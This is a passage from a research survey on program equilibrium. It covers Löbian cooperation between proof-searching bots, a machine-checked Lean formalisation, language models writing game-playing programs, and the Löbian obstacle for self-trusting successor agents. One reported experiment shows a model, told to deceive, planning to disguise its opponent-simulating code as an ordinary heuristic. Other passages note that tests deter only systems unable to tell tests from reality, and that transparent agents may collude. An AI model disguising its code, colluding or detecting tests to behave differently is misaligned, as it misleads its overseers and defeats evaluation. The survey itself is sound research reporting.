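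These matches are hard because one program's proof search may succeed only if the other's fails, while the bounded theorem applies to statements that a proof would make true.

Two more problems are to write a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length and a program for a game with a third move, "encroach", that is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The second program should aim for mutual cooperation, settle for mutual defection if that fails, and encroach only as a last resort. The theoretical problems are to develop a version of Gödel–Löb provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and to extend Barasz and Herreshoff's match calculator so that it reports how long a proof each program needs. A practical problem is to write DupocBot in a proof assistant and test whether two copies halt and cooperate on an ordinary computer. Critch and colleagues expected that they would. They also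 ask under what conditions a population that contains DupocBots will evolve until every member rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

The remaining problem is to prove Löb's theorem without the special sentence L, using a proof that refers to itself. The motive was partly practical, because such a proof might translate into a document that two organisations could sign. Inspectors would confirm that each organisation already had a policy of cooperating once it knew that the other would, and the document would contain a prediction that both will cooperate. The policies would make the prediction come true without the document enforcing anything. By the same reasoning, organisations that cooperate only because they cannot predict each other might start to defect once they become transparent.

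### Exchanging C and D

Critch and colleagues explained why a symmetry argument cannot show that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images, so they should make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it. This fails because exchanging C and D turns one program into the other without changing the proof system. If the system codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement about one move might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other, and a small difference in length can determine whether a proof search succeeds.

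Duclaux and colleagues constructed a proof system, S, in which the argument does work. S consists of Peano arithmetic with two new constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection, and the axiom

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

They also include the axiom that results from swapping the two constants. S can therefore prove that the moves are 0 and 1, but not which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

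Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S gives a proof of the exchanged statement with exactly the same length. This works because the rules of logic do not depend on the constants, the axioms of Peano arithmetic do not contain them, and the exchanged form of the new axiom is also an axiom.

A sentence of arithmetic can refer to a program only through its code number, and swapping the constants c_C and c_D does not change that number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that computes its code number from c_C and c_D. Swapping the constants then turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

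Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, which produces the same match with the players' seats swapped. The exchanged proofs have the same lengths, so every search succeeds or fails as before, and every move is reversed. CupodBot, in DupocBot's old seat, therefore plays the opposite of a. But CupodBot plays b, so b is the opposite of a. The outcome is either (C, D) or (D, C), and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it is (D, C) for every k, including small ones.

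CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects, and DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the length limit.

The result confirms the 2022 conjecture for S, which treats the two moves symmetrically by design. The conditions in the 2022 paper also allow systems that treat the moves differently, and the conjecture remains open for those systems.

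### The refuted example

Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against CooperateBot. This contradicts the 2022 paper, which gives mutual cooperation as the answer to an exercise it labels easy. The paper's answer seems right because CooperateBot never defects, so DIMCID should have no way to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

The mistake turns on what "if" means in logic, where "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. The statement that DIMCID tries to prove is therefore equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects". Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". Then

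p ↔ □ₖ(p or q).

A proof of p can be turned into a proof of "p or q" by adding a few symbols. The search would find that proof and DIMCID would defect, so a proof of p would make p true. This is the hypothesis of the bounded theorem, so p follows. The argument doesn't depend on q, so DIMCID defects against any given opponent once k is large enough. It exploits even CooperateBot, although it was meant to defend against exploitation.

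CIMCIC does not have this problem because it looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and a proof that CIMCIC cooperates is not enough to establish that statement.

The error is a good reason to check such results by machine, since Critch had proved the bounded theorem himself and the paper uses it repeatedly, including in a theorem about DIMCID. The refutation also settles one of the open matches. DIMCID defects against DupocBot, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DupocBot defects too.

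### Matches that remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against a copy of itself, and determined the outcome of 69. In each of the other nine, DupocBot or CIMCIC faces an opponent whose move depends on whether some search fails.

One of these opponents is CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program is CupodBot, symbol for symbol, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot is a different program, so no such proof exists and CupodTrollBot cooperates with it at every limit. DupocBot cooperates in return if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. That requires a proof that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. If this proof fits within the limit, the outcome is (C, C). Otherwise DupocBot defects and the outcome is (D, C).

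S can prove that any particular search fails, since it can check every candidate on a finite list, but the proof may take far more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that S cannot always prove this within the limit. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because the proof would be correct and AntiBot would then both defect and cooperate. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If S could always prove a search's failure within the search's own limit, it could prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would find that proof, which is impossible.

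The nine undecided matches are difficult because they depend on a question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If S could prove a contradiction in slightly under k symbols, it could prove anything in a few more, including that DupocBot is CupodBot. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore leads quickly to a proof of Con(n) for some n only slightly smaller than k. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, but it is not known whether S can do so in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem.

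Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε. If ε were ½ and n were a million, this lower bound would be only 1,000 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that determines whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

A theorem ruling out such short proofs would decide all nine matches. In each, DupocBot or CIMCIC would defect against an opponent that cooperates. Finding a short consistency proof would not automatically decide them the other way, because the proof for each match must also fit within the length limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their population simulations that the proofs do not fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

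The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, one of the ten open problems, is among the nine. Critch and colleagues had left three outcomes possible, and Duclaux and colleagues showed which one follows from each combination of successful and failed searches.

The same difficulty affects the bounded PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that one exists by defining it. Their program cooperates if it can prove, within k symbols each, that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. But when the opponent is DupocBot, the second proof has to show that DupocBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. The bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies if such proofs fit within the limit, and defects against both if they don't. Nobody knows whether it does what Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do. The original PrudentBot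 avoided the problem by making its second check in a stronger theory, but Duclaux and colleagues see no solution for the bounded version except a larger limit.

### What the Lean kernel checked

The formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean's kernel checks every inference in a proof regardless of who wrote it, so nobody has to trust the agents. The code leaves no proofs unfinished and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three.

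About 96,000 of the lines prove a bound on the work needed to check a proof inside the system, which Critch had only estimated. The bound Duclaux and colleagues obtained is a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length rather than a linear one, so doubling the length can multiply the bound by 65,536. With this bound, √k would be too long for the argument given earlier, but a fixed power of log k still works when k is large enough. For S, then, the cooperation of two bounded FairBots no longer depends on an unproved assumption about the work of checking proofs.

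Levine's request for an explicit threshold is still unmet, because Duclaux and colleagues show that the threshold exists but don't compute it. A rough calculation shows why the constants matter. If checking a proof of n characters took n¹⁶ characters, and the argument used (log₂ k)² in place of √k, the check would fit within k characters only once k exceeded 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The actual check may be far shorter, because 16 is only an upper bound on the degree.

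The proof searches are finite but too long to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues obtained these results by proving what the programs would do, without running the searches. Their work therefore does not answer the 2022 question about two copies cooperating on an ordinary computer. Other proofs have used Critch's theorem, but the machine check has not produced a working program that negotiates.

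ModalAgents, an earlier Lean development by A. M. Berns, covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with no limit on proof length. It is part of a 2026 library, *Formalized Agent Foundations*. Duclaux and colleagues describe only the part on modal agents, though the library's title suggests a wider scope. They claim priority only for the bounded theory.

The kernel certifies that each theorem follows from the definitions. Duclaux and colleagues leave a sceptical reader ten definitions to examine, including those of proof length and of what it means for a program to play a move, though the reader must also trust the logic library they built on. In Levine's hypothetical example of what can still go wrong, a theorem-proving tool produces a valid formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted. The kernel would reject a supposed proof that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot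 at every large k, but it cannot check whether the bounded PrudentBot is the program sought in the 2022 paper.

It also cannot show that real agents resemble these programs. According to Critch and colleagues, the theorems apply only to a reasoner that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and treat those derivations as objects that take resources to produce. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, because a reasoner without them would become more powerful by acquiring them. This suggests that capable systems could have these features, but not that they would use them as DupocBot does. DupocBot cooperates because a line of its code makes its move depend on the result of a proof search, and a trained neural network has no such line.

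Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that doesn't need to be certain of its opponent's move. It cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q = 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But this version still needs a formal proof about its opponent's source code. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and large language models. They expect that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal computations represent, could help identify the features of a model that would let other agents reason about what it will do.

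## Program games with simulated populations and language models

A DupocBot that tries every string in order would take far too long to finish its search, so researchers experimenting with program games mostly used programs that instead run a copy of the opponent, measure how closely it resembles them, or look for patterns in its text. This work continues the line of research that Tennenholtz began, and very little of it depends on Löb's theorem.

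### Simulation in place of proof

Howard had pointed out that two programs never move if each simulates the other before choosing. Oesterheld avoided this with a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies play each other. Each run has a 1 in 20 chance of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain is 20 programs long on average and exceeds 100 less than 1% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

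DefectBot can exploit this program only slightly. The program cooperates with it 1 time in 20, so DefectBot averages 1.1 points with the payoffs used earlier, while an opponent that always cooperates gets 2. In that game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. An opponent that cooperates one percentage point more often therefore loses 0.01 points and gets back 2 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.019, so its best reply is to cooperate always. The same is true for any ε below ½.

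FairBot has to prove something about its opponent, which may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prefer simulation for this reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), since it only requires running the opponent. Simulation also avoids CliqueBot's weakness, because it treats two programs that behave alike the same even if their code differs. Oesterheld borrowed FairBot's name and aim for his program, but replaced Löb's theorem with a small chance of cooperating outright.

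The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The innermost program moves first, the program that simulated it responds to that move, and so on up to the outermost program, whose response is the move actually played. Each program receives only the move immediately before its own, which limits the agreements that such programs can enforce.

Adding a third player causes more problems. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the tenth level has about 600 runs and the process may never end. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cooperation gives all three players 3 points, while a defection gives 8 points to the defector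 alone. Player 1 can fine either of them 3 points and give those points to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6 points.

A fine alone is not enough to deter player 2, who would still have 8 points after defecting and being fined. Player 3 also has to defect, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees her defect, player 1 cannot tell whether she is cheating or punishing player 3 for cheating in an earlier simulation, and so cannot tell which of them to fine.

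Cooper and colleagues propose giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, and then responds to the whole history of moves. The simulated programs count fewer numbers, so the process has to stop. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could force it down to, which is nearly everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can still sustain cooperation in the three-player example, but Cooper and colleagues prove that they cannot match Tennenholtz's theorem in every game. Exactly which outcomes they can sustain in that case is an open question.

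### Similarity in place of source code

Program games as Tennenholtz defined them would be hard to play with neural networks, because at least one of the two networks would have to take in a network as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, Oesterheld and four colleagues replaced the opponent's source code with a single number. Each agent learns only how different its decision rule, or policy, is from its opponent's. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that both came from the same code base.

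The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives the defector 1 point. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate.

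Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1. Its own agent cooperates when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time, and the other agent cooperates 90% of the time. The player gains 0.2 points from its own extra defections and loses 0.3 from its opponent's extra defections, so it ends up 0.1 points worse off. If cooperation were worth only 2 points to the other player, as in the payoffs used earlier, the gain and the loss would be equal. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since two players with thresholds of zero or less always defect.

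Oesterheld and his colleagues also proved a counterpart of Tennenholtz's theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it to, some measure of difference makes the outcome stable. The proof uses an artificial measure that is 0 when both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, much like CliqueBot's test for identical text. They also proved that, for more natural measures that meet certain conditions, the best equilibrium in symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and treats both players equally. Tennenholtz's programs and FairBot do not guarantee equal treatment.

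The experiments trained pairs of neural networks in games with more than two possible moves. The networks took turns adjusting to earn more against the current version of the other. Pairs that started from random settings generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers then added an earlier stage of training, in which a network learned to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against randomly generated policies. When networks prepared this way were trained against each other by the original method, they settled into partial cooperation, keeping some of what they had learned in the earlier stage.

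Here, learned systems were trained in a setting adapted from program equilibrium, though only in a laboratory. The setting draws on Tennenholtz's literature. The paper lists Barasz and colleagues and Critch among earlier work on transparent agents, but its own agents compare a number with a threshold and do not use proofs.

### Language models as programmers

Language models can read and write programs, so they can play program games directly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing whether models understand such programs. Its SPARC benchmark contains 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from Axelrod, a public library of strategies. A model reads one program and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the right answer.

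OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then removed the comments and disguised the class names, because a name like "Tit for Tat" reveals the strategy, and o4-mini scored 88.0%. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still scored 84.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped weaker models a great deal, raising Mistral Small from 40.2% to 79.7%. All the models were less accurate at predicting programs that use random numbers. However, the test covers only the easier part of a program game, because the opponent never reads any code. A model can pass by tracing the program for ten rounds, without reasoning about two programs whose moves depend on each other.

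In the two-player experiments, the openly available model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both sides. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, the model described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python function, which then played ten rounds. The model could see its opponent's code from the previous stage, and the function received the opponent's current code while it ran. The researchers told the model to maximise its score, to maximise it cooperatively, or to use deception where that helped. They repeated each match ten times for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

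The programs examined their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less later on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the model settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and does not need its source code. The model still studied the opponent's code between stages, then wrote a program that responded to the opponent's moves. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as developed independently of the opponent's previous strategy.

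Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no program that searched for proofs. The rules made one unlikely, since programs could use only a few standard tools and the model would have had to write a proof system from scratch. The model also had little reason to try in a repeated game where tit-for-tat does well. The program most like those in the theoretical literature was a deceptive player in the coin game, which predicted its opponent's next step by running a copy of the greedy rule from the opponent's previous code. Its written plan included an instruction to the programmer to disguise this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

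In a separate test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, was told to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on tit-for-tat if comparing the code was inconclusive. Tit-for-tat alone would produce much the same figures, so the test can't show that the programs recognised one another.

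Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population of the three kinds of player, in which a kind grows when it earns more than the average. Players told only to maximise their score took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive kind. The researchers use the term loosely when they call these results approximate program equilibria, because they compared only three sets of instructions and not every program a player could submit.

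They also mention a 2020 experiment by A. Hutter in which reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other did not reach cooperative equilibria. Their own experiments implement Tennenholtz's game in a running system of learned models. They cite the Löbian programs as background but use neither the theorem nor the programs.

### Four mechanisms for cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, kept the agents' code private. It placed six language models in four games where each player is tempted to exploit the others, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. Under the original rules, recent models defected almost every time.

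Tewolde and colleagues tried four changes to the game. *Repetition* has the same players meet many times, and *reputation* gives them new partners who can see their record. *Mediation* lets a player hand its move to a third party whose plan is public, and *contracts* let players agree on payments that depend on what they do. The researchers prove that, in theory, all four can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game.

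In practice they differed widely. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the average scores on a scale where 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for the cooperative outcome:

| Mechanism | Work credited for the idea | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories | Nowak and Sigmund, 1998 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, own record only | Nowak and Sigmund, 1998 | 0.321 |
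| Repetition | Axelrod, 1984 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Coase, 1960 | 0.801 |

The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. The score rose to 1.000 with mediation, 0.999 with contracts and 0.992 with repetition. Without a mechanism, it fell to 0.021 because selection removed the one model that had sometimes cooperated. Tewolde warns that the ranking compares particular implementations of the mechanisms. For example, the players voted on which mediator or contract to adopt, but had no similar way to agree on how to interpret a reputation.

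None of the four mechanisms is a program game or derives from the FairBot theorem. Mediation is the closest to program equilibrium, and Tennenholtz worked on both. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if only one player delegates, the other faces a defector and gets at most 1 instead of 2. Two CliqueBots are stable for the same reason, but mediation doesn't require anyone to read code, because the mediator only has to know who delegated.

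Tewolde's group next used the same framework to test more mechanisms, including similarity-based cooperation. Language models generally cooperated more when told that they were similar to the other player. But they cooperated about as much when the similarity score was arbitrary as when it came from a meaningful comparison of their decisions, and they tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. In the theory, cooperating is in a player's interest because planning to defect changes the score and loses the other player's cooperation. An arbitrary score doesn't change with a player's plans, so models that rely on it can be exploited.

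Program games have had little visible effect on how developers compare their models. Tewolde and colleagues found only two multi-agent benchmarks among the hundreds that three popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026, and neither involved a program game.

### Populations that include DupocBot

Löb's theorem matters in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, who built a population from eight toy programs. DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot search for proofs, and the other six include CooperateBot, DefectBot and a one-shot version of tit-for-tat. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers took the result of each match from their theorems instead of running the programs, then fed the table of results into a standard model of selection.

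In the first version of the game, every program can see its opponent's exact code. This game has equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with no cooperation, and one equilibrium in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. Every simulated population reached full cooperation, whatever its starting mixture. In most of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and tit-for-tat, which also earn 2 points as long as everyone cooperates.

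DupocBot can play this part because two copies of it cooperate, a table entry that follows from the bounded form of Löb's theorem. On the scale of uses set out at the beginning, this is a theorem used in another proof, whose result then became data for a simulation. The experiment doesn't show that a population needs proofs to cooperate, because the eight programs don't include CliqueBot, which would also have formed a fully cooperative equilibrium. The runs also don't resolve a LessWrong commenter's doubt about whether cooperation would last in an evolving population. In this model, a program's share changes only when it earns more or less than average, so no program can spread by chance.

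Duclaux and colleagues then replaced each program's view of its opponent's code with a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs the opponent is. The program works out which of the eight it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a level called its caution. If there is a 70% chance that the opponent is DupocBot and a 30% chance that it is DefectBot, a DupocBot with caution 0.6 cooperates and one with caution 0.8 defects. The first will sometimes cooperate with a defector, so it loses the guarantee that the original DupocBot had.

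Visibility should matter because a program can reward or punish only what it can detect. A theorem shows that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the player wants, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues apply the point to testing, which can deter bad behaviour only if the system under test cannot tell a test from the real situation.

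In the simulations, transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the evidence removes, from 0 to 1. When caution is 0.8 and the evidence is based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and at a caution of 1 they need full transparency. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycle without settling. Duclaux and colleagues see the results as both hopeful and a warning, since agents that know enough about one another to cooperate may also know enough to collude.

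The exact threshold means little outside this set-up. With caution at 0.5, it is 0.14 if the evidence concerns behaviour and 0.07 if it concerns the text of the code. The results also depend on the researchers' assumption that DupocBot defects against two of the other seven programs, since the outcomes of those matches are undecided. If it is assumed to cooperate in both, 95.9% of populations, rather than all, reach full cooperation when the code is fully visible. When the code is partially visible, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

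## Trusting a successor: the Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, also stops a machine that acts only on proofs from handing its work to a better machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with the same goals. Those agents can do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

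### Where the approval fails

Suppose a machine has a goal G and reasons in a formal theory T, such as PA. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. It now considers building a faster successor with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. Under its own rule, this parent machine must first prove in T that building the successor leads to G. The natural argument has three steps:

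1. The successor will take some action c. (Assume the parent can show that the successor will find an action that passes its test.)
2. The successor takes c only if T proves "c leads to G". The parent can verify this from the successor's code.
3. Therefore c does lead to G, and G will be achieved.

The third step infers φ from "T proves φ", where φ is "c leads to G". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this inference valid only if T already proves φ.

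If the parent knew which action c was, it could look for the proof of φ itself. But a parent cannot predict everything a more capable successor will do, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require it to approve the successor without such predictions. They call this requirement the Vingean principle. The parent then needs the third step for every action the successor might take. If T allowed that step for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that each action leads to G, including blowing up the laboratory, and the parent could approve any of them.

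The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be PA plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ". Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and T₃ the same about T₂. A machine that reasons in T₃ can complete the third step for a successor that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses PA. The sequence can continue past PA because strong theories can prove the consistency of parts of themselves. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which Paul Christiano co-wrote, notes that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. But a successor limited to such a part uses a still weaker theory. Each generation may have better hardware, but it must reason in a weaker theory than its parent, and starting from T₁₀₀₀ only delays the point at which the sequence ends.

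### Hiding the countdown

The draft's other construction, known as parametric polymorphism, avoids this decline by leaving the number of remaining steps unspecified. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never reveal, and for every formula φ the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Here T is the whole theory, including this axiom. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything T proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the axiom true for κ = 1, so everything T proves is also true for κ = 1, and so on for every whole number.

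Suppose, as a simplified case, that the goal is to avoid a catastrophe for the next κ steps. The successor starts one step later and acts only if T proves that κ safe steps will follow. From this the parent can infer κ − 1 safe steps after the successor starts. The parent checks the current step directly, which brings the total back to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Every generation can therefore use the same theory.

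The drawback is that T can't include the axiom κ > 0. If it did, T could prove its own consistency (take "0 = 1" as φ), and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So every approval has to hold even if κ is 0. This works for avoiding a catastrophe but not for a goal such as "someone presses the button within κ steps", which is false when κ is 0. The parent could assume that κ is greater than 5, but its successor could then assume only that κ is greater than 4, so the bound would again shrink with each successor.

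Unlimited trust in successors is undesirable for goals of this kind. A machine that had to get a button pressed eventually could reason that its successor will act only after proving that the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press the button now. If every successor reasons the same way, none of them ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* pointed out that no agent learns anything about κ, so no later agent will discover that κ is too small, and the chain can always continue. The commenter also noted that these results cover agents that accept any good enough plan, or that improve on a fallback plan, but not agents that find the best plan.

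Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces the predicate for what an agent can prove with one for what it may assert. In one version, the second agent can think but not act, so the first agent only has to judge particular conclusions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its code.

### A probability in place of truth

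Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried giving up certainty instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called their result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Such a definition would let someone write a sentence that means "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction.

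The four researchers replaced truth with a function P that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It obeys a reflection principle, which holds for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P therefore describes its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. To see why this avoids the contradiction, let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were 0.9, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 0.95", and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. The same argument rules out every value below 1, so P(G) is 1. P then assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and also to "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on for every fraction below 1. No finite set of these statements is contradictory.

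The proof that such a P exists starts with the set of coherent assignments, which obey the laws of probability and give the axioms probability 1. An assignment Q correctly describes an assignment P if Q gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever that statement is true. Every P has at least one correct description, and any average of two correct descriptions is also correct. If a sequence of assignments converges, and so do their descriptions, the limit of the descriptions correctly describes the limit of the assignments. This step relies on the strict inequalities. If the limiting value of P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the values in the sequence eventually do too, even if they never equal the limit. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some assignment correctly describes itself, but it does not provide a way to compute one.

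An agent that uses P to approve a successor that also uses P also needs P to assign positive probability to the claim that P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. But P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 1, while the claim implies, by the argument above, that P(G) equals 1. P must therefore assign the claim probability 0, even though it is true. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives a formal proof.

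P is also wrong about numbers. It assigns probability 1 to the gap between P(G) and 1 being positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n, which is possible only if some numbers are larger than all the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that every coherent P that obeys the principle has this defect.

Christiano presented the work at Harvard in October 2013, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). In philosophy, *How to express self-referential probability* develops an alternative in which some sentences have a range of probabilities rather than a single value.

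### Agents that compare expected value

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would approve a successor like itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several results of that kind for updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

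One version of the theory chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what an agent does and not on how it decides. A policy that includes rewriting the agent then does no better than one that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and never has to trust a later calculation.

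Another version chooses each action separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice now, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem for this version assumes that such failures don't occur and that each rewrite changes only one decision. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future best action as accurately as if it had already found that action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

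*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the last assumption. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, rewriting itself can look at most ε better to the agent than not rewriting. The error does not grow during the proof, but the agent may still prefer to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that such theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice. Logical inductors, which learn to trust their own later beliefs, seem a natural replacement for the idealised probabilities, but an attempt to combine them with updateless decision theory did not produce a tiling theorem. *Understanding Trust* still cites both 2013 papers as early drafts.

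### Successors chosen by testing

Bill Hibbard objected to the whole approach in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. He also argued that a machine that proves things about its environment still has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistics.

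Self-improving software has developed as Hibbard described. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the change raises expected utility. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes a passage in which Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that the later Darwin Gödel Machine instead selects its descendants by their benchmark scores.

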